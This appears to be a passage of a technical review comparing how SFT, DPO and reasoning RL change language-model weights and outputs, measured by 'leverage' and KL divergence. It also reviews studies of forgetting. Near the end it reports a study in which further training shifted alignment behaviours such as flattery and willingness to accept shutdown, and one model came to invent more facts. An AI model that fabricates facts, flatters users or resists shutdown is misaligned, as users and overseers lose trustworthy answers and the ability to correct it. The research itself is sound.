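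Shiromani calculated δ for each update at every position of a fixed text of about 51,000 tokens, taken from web pages, chats, mathematics and code, and averaged the KL over positions. For comparison, Shiromani did the same for random weight changes, in which the change to each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Leverage is the update's KL divided by the average KL of the random changes. Doubling either kind of weight change doubles every δ and quadruples the KL, so size cancels out and leverage depends only on the direction of the update.

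Suppose a model's weights can move in 1,000 independent directions, and its outputs are 1,000 times as sensitive to one of them as to each of the others. If the sensitivity to each ordinary direction is 1, the average over all directions is about 2. An update along the sensitive direction then has a leverage of about 500, and an update along any other has a leverage of about 0.5.

Leverage can also be turned into an equivalent random change. Because KL grows with the square of the size, a random change must be √leverage times as large as the update to have the same effect on the outputs:

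equivalent random change = relative displacement × √leverage.

An update that moves the weights by 0.1 per cent with a leverage of 400 is therefore equivalent to a random change of 2 per cent. For scale, a random change of 1 per cent in Qwen2.5-0.5B produces a KL of about 0.01 nats per token.

### The released stages

Each row below measures a stage from the checkpoint that came just before it:

| Stage | Models | Updates | Relative displacement | Leverage |
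|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | Olmo-3-7B | 2 | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| SFT | Olmo-3-7B | 2 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| RL-Zero | Olmo-3-7B | 5 | 0.0006 to 0.0015 | 388 to 1,508 |
| Reasoning RL after DPO | Olmo-3-7B, Tülu 3 8B | 3 | 0.0007 to 0.0011 | 410 to 665 |
| DPO | Olmo-3-7B, Tülu 3 8B, Zephyr-7B | 4 | 0.0004 to 0.0014 | 378 to 22,570 |
| DPO | OLMo 2 1B | 1 | 0.00085 | 1,452 |
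| Reasoning RL after DPO | OLMo 2 1B | 1 | 0.00053 | 563 |

DPO and reasoning RL moved the weights by similar amounts, at least a hundred times less than SFT did in Olmo-3-7B. DPO usually had higher leverage than reasoning RL, by a factor of 36 in Tülu 3 8B. The exception is Zephyr, whose DPO update had a leverage of 378, lower than that of any reasoning run in the table.

The late pretraining rows cover long stretches of training that end at the released base model. The weights moved by more than a third of their norm, yet the outputs changed no more than expected from a random change of that size. Leverage measures only how much the outputs changed, not whether they got better. Pretraining improved the model, whereas a random change of 37 per cent would damage it.

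Shiromani explains the low value with a simple model of late pretraining, in which noise in the gradients pushes the weights around and the loss pulls them back. Both forces are stronger in directions that affect the outputs more, and they balance so that the weights wander equally far in every direction. Over a long enough stretch, the net movement therefore resembles a random one. Shorter stretches should have higher leverage, and they did. On prose, leverage was between 4 and 15 over 814 steps and had fallen to about 1 by 30,000 steps. On mathematics and code, it remained as high as 25 over some longer stretches, which the model does not explain.

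The KL also varied a lot between tokens, as it did in the token-by-token comparisons of Qwen models. For the released updates, a tenth of the positions contributed between 43 and 77 per cent of the total KL.

### DPO and reasoning RL in OLMo 2 1B

OLMo 2 1B went through DPO and then reasoning RL. DPO changed the weights by 0.085 per cent of their norm, with a leverage of 1,452. Multiplying the weight change by the square root of the leverage gives the size of the random change that would affect the outputs equally, which for DPO is about 3.2 per cent of the weight norm. Reasoning RL changed the weights by 0.053 per cent, with a leverage of 563, which is equivalent to a random change of about 1.3 per cent. These equivalents are calculated from Shiromani's figures and do not appear in the preprint.

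Squaring the ratio of the two, using unrounded values, suggests that DPO produced 6.6 times the KL of reasoning RL. But DPO started from the SFT checkpoint, while reasoning RL started from the DPO model. Shiromani found that a random change has 1.68 times as much effect at the DPO model as at the SFT checkpoint. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio to about 4.

The choice of text matters even more. Shiromani repeated the measurement on two short samples, one of worked mathematics problems in plain prose and one of Wikipedia articles:

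| Text | Leverage of DPO | Leverage of reasoning RL | DPO as a random change | Reasoning RL as a random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1,452 | 563 | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Worked mathematics | 1,247 | 1,354 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia | 733 | 77 | 2.3% | 0.5% |

Reasoning RL had slightly more leverage than DPO on mathematics, but about a tenth as much on Wikipedia. It hardly affected ordinary prose in this model. The figure for the mixed test text depends on the share of mathematics in that text, which is about a third.

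Neither model wrote any of these texts. The KL figures for chat RLHF from 2020 to 2022 come from responses that the trained model wrote itself, and a model may differ more from its predecessor on its own responses than on text it didn't write. Its own response can also start in a new way and lead to contexts that never occur in a fixed text.

The accuracy of the small-change formula is less of a concern here, because its estimates for both OLMo 2 updates were within about 6 per cent of the KL between the actual checkpoints.

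The same arithmetic for the other pipelines, on the mixed text, gives these equivalent random changes:

| Pipeline | DPO | Reasoning RL that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 3.2% | 1.3% |

DPO has the larger figure in all four, including Olmo-3 Think, where it moved the weights less than half as far as the RL that followed. The gap in Olmo-3 Think is small, and a difference between starting checkpoints as large as the one in OLMo 2 would nearly close it. The Tülu figure for DPO is rough because the formula held at 30 per cent of the DPO update but not at the full update.

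The five RL-Zero runs come to between 2.5 and 3.4 per cent. Their leverage varied fourfold, but the runs with higher leverage had moved less, so their effects on the outputs were similar. SFT can't be converted in this way, because in the two Olmo-3 SFT updates the formula held over only the first 3 per cent of the distance.

### Coordinated changes

An update could have high leverage because it changed the most sensitive weights or because it changed many weights in a coordinated way. To distinguish these explanations, Shiromani kept the size of each weight's change but randomised its sign.

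Scrambling the updates removed almost all of their effect. The real DPO update in OLMo 2 1B had 1,012 times the KL of its scrambled version, and the reasoning RL update had 474 times. The scrambled updates had little more effect than ordinary random changes of the same size. Olmo-3 Instruct's DPO update depended most on which weights had changed, but even its scrambled version had only about four times the effect of a random change.

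Suppose 1,000 weights each shift the same score by 0.001. The shifts add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.03 if their signs are random, because most of them cancel. KL depends on the square of the total shift, so it is about 1,000 times larger when the signs match. An update made of tiny changes can therefore have a large effect on the outputs. Update sparsity ignores signs, so it doesn't capture most of what gives these updates their effect.

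Coordination also makes an update redundant. In DARE, a technique for merging fine-tuned models, each weight's change survives with probability p, and the survivors are multiplied by 1/p to make up for the rest. Dropping changes at random adds an error. Relative to the KL of the whole update, the predicted error is

(1 − p) / (p · s),

where s is the ratio of the real update's KL to that of its sign-scrambled version. For reasoning RL in OLMo 2 1B, s is 474. Keeping a random tenth of the changes should therefore cause an error of 1.9 per cent, and Shiromani measured 2.0 per cent. With one change in a hundred, the prediction was 21 per cent and the measurement 22.

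For the Olmo-3 SFT updates, s is only 3.0 to 3.5. By the same formula, keeping a tenth of those changes would add an error more than twice as large as the update's own effect.

In the DARE test, a random tenth of the weight changes, scaled up, has nearly the same effect on the outputs as all of them. This is some evidence against the idea that RL works through one particular subnetwork. But the test compares output probabilities, and a small difference in KL could still affect accuracy.

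### Leverage falls with distance

The released stages differ in distance as well as in kind, so SFT's low leverage could simply result from how far it moved the weights. Shiromani tested this with training runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, all with float32 master weights. SFT and DPO used the same chat dataset. GRPO used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the table, the KL per token is the product of leverage, squared displacement and the measured effect of a random change:

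| Training | Relative displacement, first to last checkpoint | Leverage | KL in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0014 to 0.0060 | 59 to 8 | 0.011 to 0.028 |
| DPO | 0.0009 to 0.0029 | 198 to 92 | 0.016 to 0.076 |
| GRPO | 0.0004 to 0.00095 | 249 to 294 | 0.004 to 0.026 |

Leverage can fall while a model keeps moving away from its starting point. Between the first and last checkpoints of the SFT run, the weights' distance from the start grew about fourfold and the KL grew by a factor of 2.5. At constant leverage, the KL would have grown about eighteenfold. Later SFT steps therefore increasingly moved the weights in directions that affect the outputs less. Leverage did not decline this way under GRPO at any of three learning rates, or in the released reasoning run of OLMo 2 1B, where it stayed between 480 and 620 at all 13 published checkpoints.

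Displacement seems to explain most of the gap in leverage between SFT and DPO. In the released 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, DPO typically had several hundred times the leverage of SFT. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, at an equal displacement of about 0.001, DPO had only two to four times as much.

The level of leverage varies with model size, but the pattern stays the same. SFT on Qwen2.5-7B had a leverage of 804 after moving the weights by 0.0005, and 235 at 0.001. The released RL-Zero and reasoning RL updates had 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of this SFT run at the same displacement. A short SFT run can also have a leverage in the hundreds, so such values are not unique to RL.

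DPO had higher leverage than reasoning RL in the OLMo 2, Olmo-3 and Tülu pipelines, but this order also may not hold generally. In the small Qwen model, GRPO had a leverage of 294 at a displacement of 0.00095, while DPO runs with the same batch size averaged 177 at 0.001. GRPO trained on mathematics, which may have favoured it because the test text is partly mathematics, and each GRPO run lasted only 150 steps.

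### The loss and the batch size

DPO's high leverage in the released models depends heavily on the recipe. Shiromani repeated the OLMo 2 1B DPO stage twice. Both repeats reproduced the released model's share of unchanged weights, and they had leverages of 1,447 and 1,504, compared with 1,452 for the released model. A plainer DPO recipe starting from the same SFT checkpoint had a leverage of only 237 to 311 at nearly the same displacement.

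At the plain recipe's average of 273, DPO is equivalent to a random change of about 1.4 per cent, close to the 1.3 per cent for reasoning RL. The finding that DPO changed OLMo 2's outputs more than reasoning RL did therefore depends on the recipe. Another developer could have used DPO, moved the weights as far, and found hardly any difference between DPO and reasoning RL.

The two recipes differ in several settings. Standard DPO compares the total log-probability of the preferred response with that of the rejected one. The released recipe compares the averages per token, which stops long responses from dominating, and it uses a different strength setting. It also trains on 128 preference pairs per step where the plain recipe used 8, and on different data. Shiromani removed one component at a time from the released recipe and compared leverage at equal displacement:

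| Version of the recipe | Leverage of the full recipe relative to this version |
|---|---|
| Without the released loss | 5.5 to 7.3 times |
| Without the released data | 1.8 times |
| With a shorter context | about the same |
| Without the released loss or data | 3.8 to 4.6 times |

A further test varied the batch size while keeping the released loss and data and holding the learning rate constant. At a displacement of 0.0004, leverage averaged 2,236 with batches of 128 and 500 with batches of 8. Batch size made little difference with the standard loss on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so its effect seems to depend on the loss. Larger batches may raise leverage because averaging over more pairs removes noise from each step, but the experiment doesn't test this.

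The loss also affects how leverage changes with distance. With the per-token loss and the plain recipe's other settings, leverage stayed flat or rose slightly, much as it did in the GRPO runs.

### How much of the distance is SFT

Other comparisons of SFT and RL use different measures of size. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team trained two base models both ways and computed the sum of the absolute weight changes, divided by the sum of the absolute weights before and after:

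| Base model | After RL | After SFT | SFT relative to RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00143 | 0.00347 | 2.4 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00136 | 0.00944 | 6.9 times |

This ratio differs from relative displacement in two ways. Its denominator counts the weights twice, and it sums absolute values instead of squares, so a few large changes affect it less. If the changes and the weights have distributions of the same shape, the relative displacement is twice the ratio. RL would then have moved both models by roughly 0.003, somewhat more than in the Olmo and Tülu runs.

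SFT moved the Qwen models only 2.4 and 6.9 times as far as RL did, compared with more than a hundred times in Olmo-3. The Qwen team matched SFT and RL on the amount of data and the number of training steps. This makes the comparison fairer but not equal, because the learning rate also affects how far each step moves the weights. The comparison also depends on whether the team matched RL steps or weight updates, since one RL step in their DAPO recipe contains 16 weight updates.

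In *GRRR* (September 2026), Qi, Tang and Zhu measured how much each training stage contributes to the total distance from the base model. They studied 12 training pipelines, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Where RL followed SFT, the RL update was 0.004 to 0.17 times the size of the combined change. They count DPO as RL, so this range covers preference tuning as well as reasoning RL.

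Even an RL update at the top of that range adds little to the total distance, because the two updates are nearly at right angles. If SFT moves the weights by 1 and RL then moves them by 0.17 at a right angle, the total distance is √(1 + 0.17²), or about 1.014. In half of the 12 cases, the RL update pointed slightly backwards along the SFT update, by more than chance would predict, which suggests that RL undid a small part of SFT's change.

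Qi and colleagues also tested which parts of an update improve the model. A weight matrix works like a set of channels, each of which detects one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output at a certain strength. An update can change these strengths, connect the input of one channel to the output of another, or add patterns that the matrix did not use before. When they removed the changes in strength from 25 updates that had improved mathematics test scores, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's in 24 cases.

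That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because in most of the updates the changes in strength made up about 1 per cent or less of the squared size, so removing them was unlikely to matter. One pipeline allowed a better test. Removing its changes in strength lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing an equally large random part of the update lowered it by 15.2.

The exception among the 25 was SFT on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using responses from DeepSeek-R1. Without the changes in strength, the model's score fell by 20.3 points, and it wrote "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46, often without reaching a conclusion.

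For RL updates, either of the other two kinds of change alone often recovered most of the improvement, while SFT updates more often depended on one of them. Like the DARE result, this suggests that RL updates are redundant, although this test measured accuracy rather than KL.

Qi and colleagues also report a controlled comparison in which an SFT run and an RL run produced updates nearly identical in size and direction. They conclude that data and compute affect the geometry of the update more than the choice of algorithm does. SFT stages also differ widely in how far they move the weights. Shiromani measured a distance of 0.026 for the SFT stage of Tülu 3 8B, about a sixth of the distance for the SFT stage of Olmo-3-7B.

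SFT can also affect how far RL later moves the weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with SFT for either 2 or 32 epochs (passes through the data) and then applied RL. In both cases, RL moved the weights much less than SFT had. RL moved the weights less after 32 epochs of SFT than after 2, even though the gradients were larger, and it improved the model less.

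Liu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity. After the longer SFT, the model was almost certain of each next token, so its sampled responses varied less and RL had fewer alternatives to reinforce. A small weight change during RL may therefore reflect the earlier SFT as much as any general property of RL.

### Online RLHF and longer runs

None of these measurements isolates chat RLHF. Unlike DPO, chat RLHF trains on responses freshly sampled from the model, which could affect leverage. In Shiromani's runs, standard DPO and SFT lost leverage as the weights moved, while GRPO, which also trains on the model's own responses, did not. But DPO with the per-token loss, which does not sample from the model, also kept its leverage, so sampling is not the only possible cause.

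Shiromani's set includes chat models trained with both SFT and RLHF. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is at a combined distance of 0.013 from its base model after both stages. If the proportions were like those in the other pipelines, nearly all of that distance would come from SFT.

The reasoning runs are also small compared with those behind leading models, and the released models in Shiromani's main table have at most 8 billion parameters. Longer RL can move weights further. The reasoning runs DeepScaleR and ProRL started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's responses. DeepScaleR moved the weights by 0.0008. ProRL, which was designed to test prolonged training, moved them by 0.0032, four times as far, but the earlier SFT had moved them 37 times as far as ProRL did.

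If leverage stays constant in longer runs, the change in outputs, measured by KL, grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Reasoning RL in OLMo 2 1B would then have matched DPO's effect on the mixed text if it had moved the weights only about twice as far as it did. It is unknown whether leverage stays constant over a run much longer than 2,600 steps.

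## Forgetting compared with supervised fine-tuning

SFT moved the weights of Olmo-3-7B more than a hundred times as far as reasoning RL did. Whether that matters to a user depends on which abilities the model loses. Researchers test this by training a model on a new task and then retesting its older abilities. RL usually reduces earlier performance much less than SFT does, even when both teach the new task equally well. KL divergence is the best predictor of this forgetting found so far, though it works better in a toy network than in language models.

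### The same gain at a lower cost

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained one set of models on each task with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, and another set with SFT on the same prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example solutions for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry, and the researchers kept only solutions with the correct final answer. They used six benchmarks to test abilities the model already had, including common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and programming.

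A single RL run and a single SFT run could differ only because one was trained harder. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-benchmark scores that each method kept at the same accuracy on the new task. The learning rates overlapped, at 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL and 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, so the lower rates that RL normally uses can't fully explain the difference in forgetting.

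As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models' scores on earlier tasks barely changed, while the SFT models' scores on them fell. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on the chemistry task.

A benchmark score can also fall because a model's answer format has changed, even though it has retained the knowledge being tested. To check for this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score that is 1 when the same paragraphs are close together in both models. The RL model scored 0.94 against its starting checkpoint and the SFT model scored 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task.

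In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with other models and tasks. Their SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the change in accuracy on the target task and the average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number.

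| Starting checkpoint | Target task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
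| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT gained more than GRPO on instruction following, so part of its larger loss there may result from that larger gain. That explanation doesn't apply to Countdown, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing.

RL also preserved the Llama model's conversational ability. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that counts wins against GPT-4, the model won 41.6 per cent of comparisons before training, 42.0 per cent after RL on Countdown, and none after SFT on Countdown.

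### Even and odd digits

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many completed training runs. These take a lot of compute with a language model, so they used a three-layer network that classifies small images. The network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to do a variant of digit recognition called ParityMNIST, using 500 images for each task. In ParityMNIST, any digit with the same parity as the one pictured is a correct label. The researchers then trained the network further on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot.

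Like most writing tasks, this one has many perfect solutions. The starting network had learned to spread its answers over the five correct labels, and RL rewarded any correct label. One version of SFT taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, which is equally accurate but quite different from what it did before. If the network began with a probability of 0.2 on each correct label, always answering 0 for even digits would move it log 5, or about 1.6 nats, from its starting point, while keeping the equal spread would not move it at all.

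With about 500 models per method, counting checkpoints saved during training, the researchers fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the fitted curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(starting‖trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained‖starting) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between the outputs | 0.80 |
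| Euclidean distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by sensitivity | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

When forgetting was plotted against KL, RL and SFT fell on the same curve, as did two SFT runs with different arbitrary labels. Forgetting and KL both tend to grow during a run, which alone would produce some correlation. But weight change also grows during a run, and it predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. Some networks' weights changed a lot with little forgetting, and others showed the reverse.

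The results for the two directions of KL are so close in this table that the experiment provides little evidence about which one matters. In the language models, a quadratic in KL(starting‖trained) had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

The researchers also varied the KL while still training with SFT. They worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point and used those as the SFT examples. The resulting networks forgot less than the RL networks did. SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. In this setting, forgetting depended more on the network's final distribution than on the training algorithm.

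It is still odd that the KL on digits predicts the damage to performance on clothing images, since it is computed without any of those images. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps with a larger KL on digits also pointed more in the direction that worsens performance on clothing, but they say they can't explain why.

### Fresh responses or wrong answers

RL differs from SFT in at least two ways that could keep the KL small. It trains on responses the model has just written, and it pushes down the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task with four training methods:

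| | Fresh responses from the model itself | Fixed responses from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Trains on right answers only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. In the 1–0 version, a correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, which amounts to continual SFT on the model's latest correct answers. SimPO, a preference method like DPO, compared correct responses with incorrect ones from an outside model.

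1–0 REINFORCE and GRPO, which both trained on fresh responses, reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with less KL and less forgetting. Using fresh responses seems to matter more than using wrong answers, although the comparison covers only one task and SimPO differs from the other methods in its loss as well as its data.

### Three answers to one question

A small example shows how imitation can take a model farther than it needs to go. Suppose a question has three possible answers. A and B are correct and C is wrong, and the starting checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Each trained model below is correct 99 per cent of the time:

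| Model | A | B | C | KL(trained‖starting) | KL(starting‖trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal RL | 84.9% | 14.1% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| RL in many small steps | 96.1% | 2.9% | 1% | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| SFT on examples of A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| SFT on examples of B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.16 | 3.25 |

Ideal RL removes most of C and keeps A and B in their original ratio of six to one. SFT trains the model to match the teacher's answers. If the teacher mostly writes A, the model stays nearly as close to the base model as it would with RL. If the teacher mostly writes B, the model must shift from its usual answer to one it rarely wrote, and the KL is several times larger for the same accuracy. RL seldom causes this shift, because the model samples A six times as often as B and both earn the same reward.

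### The nearest perfect policy

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for binary rewards. Under the theorem's assumptions, policy gradient converges to the policy with the smallest KL(trained‖starting) among those that always earn the reward. They call this preference for nearby solutions RL's razor.

The proof treats training as two alternating operations. First, take the current model's responses and discard the wrong ones. For any policy q that is always correct, and a current policy p,

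KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p given a correct answer) − log P(correct),

where P(correct) is the chance that p answers correctly. The second term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals p restricted to its correct answers. Discarding the wrong responses therefore gives the perfect policy nearest to the current one. The second operation fits the model to those remaining responses, and then the cycle repeats.

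The equation divides the distance into a part that accuracy requires and a part that comes from choosing among correct answers. For the starting checkpoint in the example, the required part is −log 0.7, or 0.36 nats. A model that always answered B would have a distance of 2.30 nats, of which 1.95 would come from preferring B to the other correct answers.

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses and that the model can reach some policy that is always correct. It also assumes that the available policies form an exponential family, which means that averaging the log-probabilities of any two gives another policy in the family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally satisfy this. The detailed version of the theorem also assumes that every available policy gives every response some probability. Taken literally, this rules out an always-correct policy, which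 would give wrong responses zero probability, so the result can only describe a limit.

The theorem also requires each fit to be complete, or the errors across fits to add up to a finite total. Ordinary policy gradient instead takes one small step and then samples again. In the three-answer example, with one adjustable score per answer, the average gradient at first raises A's score six times as fast as B's because A comes up six times as often. As a result, the row for small steps ends with 96.1 per cent on A. If this training continued indefinitely, it would put all the probability on A and never reach the theorem's solution. The end point is still much closer to the base model than SFT on B is, so the general argument still holds, but real RL can narrow a model's answers more than the theorem suggests.

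The theorem also concerns KL(trained‖starting), while the best predictor of forgetting is the opposite direction, KL(starting‖trained), which is infinite if the trained model never gives an answer that the starting model sometimes gave. But if the rate of each wrong answer is fixed and nonzero, both directions are smallest when the correct answers keep their old proportions relative to one another, so the difference matters less than it might.

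### Where KL predicts badly

Chen and colleagues measured the KL in their own runs and found a looser relation. Across two small models, three methods and three tasks, KL(starting‖trained) had a correlation of 0.52 with the loss on other tasks. A straight line with that correlation accounts for only 27 per cent of the variation. GRPO consistently had the smallest KL and the smallest loss within each task, but other comparisons went wrong:

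| Starting checkpoint | Target task | Training | KL(starting‖trained) | Loss elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | General knowledge | SFT on a teacher's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | General knowledge | SFT on its own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | General knowledge | SFT on its own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

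In the first two rows, the run with the smaller KL forgot more. GRPO on Countdown had more than 20 times the KL of the Qwen run and forgot nothing. Some of this mismatch must come from the tasks, since a KL over whole responses grows with their length. The estimates also used only 100 examples each. The relation between KL and forgetting may hold for one model on one task and still be useless for comparing tasks. That limits its use for comparing chat RLHF with reasoning RL, which train on different prompts and produce responses of different lengths.

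The runs that trained a model on its own answers are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt from the starting checkpoint and kept the correct ones. By the equation above, such responses come from the nearest perfect policy, so imitating them should cause very little forgetting, but it caused a lot. This is likely because a handful of responses represents the whole distribution poorly. Two passes over the same few texts can make a model nearly certain of their exact wording, which moves it away from the policy that generated them.

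Results with fresher data fit this explanation. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each epoch, SFT matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with mild or no forgetting. The responses do not have to be new at every step, so obtaining the benefit of RL would take less compute.

### Rival explanations

Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, so one can't explain why their RL models forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty and found similar trade-offs between learning the target task and forgetting, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions.

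Their own explanation starts from the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimises. SFT minimises KL(target‖trained), which makes the model cover everything in the examples. Penalised RL minimises KL(trained‖target), which lets the model concentrate on part of the target. One might expect penalised RL to forget more, because it can abandon old behaviour altogether, and it did in a simulation where the model was a single bell curve. At the same progress on the new task, the model lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour under the RL objective and 0.64 under the SFT objective.

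The order reversed when the model had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one that could move towards the new task. The RL objective moved the second peak and barely changed the first, while the SFT objective drew probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues consider two peaks the better analogy because language models have many kinds of behaviour. But when they placed the new task farther from the model's second peak, the RL objective also began to cause forgetting.

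Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, put more weight on which problems cause an update. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images, on seven tasks in sequence. After the last task, accuracy was below each task's best value by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On the first task, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 76.1 per cent with SFT and from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent with GRPO.

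The comparison favours RL in two ways. The learning rate for SFT was ten times as high, and the methods didn't learn every task equally well. On questions about pathology images, SFT raised the score from 21.8 per cent to 62.2, while GRPO raised it to 41.3. Because GRPO learned less on this task, it would be expected to change the model less.

In a revision of June 2026, Lai and colleagues argue that GRPO forgets less because it updates selectively. GRPO learns nothing from a problem whose responses all earn the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer regardless. GRPO does work this way, but their own follow-up gives little support to the idea that this is why it forgets less. They removed the problems that the model could not solve in a few attempts, about half the data, and forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If GRPO forgets less because it ignores such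 problems, removing them should not have increased forgetting.

The Shenfeld and Chen papers both argue against an earlier explanation by Lai and colleagues for why reinforcement learning forgets less, but they describe it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as learning from wrong answers, which the 1–0 REINFORCE result contradicts. Chen and colleagues describe it as the way GRPO computes advantages. They tested that with plain REINFORCE, which also forgot little on most tasks. But plain REINFORCE learned much less, gaining 7.5 points on Countdown with the larger Llama model where GRPO gained 60.4, so its low forgetting is weaker evidence against the explanation than it appears.

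RL still lowered some scores in the image experiments. ReMax, another RL algorithm, cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, from 47.5 to 35.4 per cent when the prompt asked for reasoning, but the score rose from 40.0 to 41.0 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer directly. The model had evidently kept the knowledge but become worse at using it while reasoning. GRPO without a KL penalty kept its accuracy on the seven tasks, but training became unstable and needed restarts. Its score on a test for objects that are not in the picture also fell, from 86.6 to 74.2 per cent with reasoning.

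### Changes to earlier alignment

A model can also forget its chat training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) reports how further training on mathematics or programming, with SFT or GRPO, affected four chat-trained models. It covers 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery of the user, bias and willingness to accept shutdown.

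Results moved by an average of 4.96 percentage points under SFT and 1.53 under GRPO. With a margin of 5 points, 18 of 60 results counted as shifted after SFT and 3 after GRPO. All three GRPO shifts were in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at refusing disguised harmful requests and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but invented more facts. Reasoning RL therefore left most of the earlier chat training as it was.

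These figures count gains as well as losses, and SFT improved about as many results as it worsened. The setup also somewhat favored RL, which had a small KL penalty, a quarter to half of SFT's learning rate, and fewer than half as many steps. Each result comes from a single training run.

Elcock and colleagues also added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models. On a finer set of measurements, the average change fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 2.29 with the strongest penalty. This is consistent with the idea that distance matters more than the algorithm. The penalty reduced improvements as well as damage, since it only keeps the model near where it began.

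### Chat RLHF and the alignment tax

Researchers noticed forgetting in chat RLHF well before reasoning RL existed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and reported that people preferred it to GPT-3, although it scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. Its scores fell on answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. They called this an "alignment tax" because the alignment training lowered performance on tasks that may matter. They wanted to avoid it because it encourages people to use unaligned models that are more capable on those tasks.

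To counter this, they mixed ordinary pretraining text into RL, so that each update also raised the probability of that text. The drops in performance shrank on all these benchmarks. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Labellers liked the responses about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining text. It reduced the reward considerably, and performance on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, whether the penalty measured distance from the SFT checkpoint or from GPT-3. The penalty applied to responses to users' prompts, while the pretraining text trained the model on the kind of writing the benchmarks use. Here too, distance measured on new prompts does not fully predict performance on old tasks.

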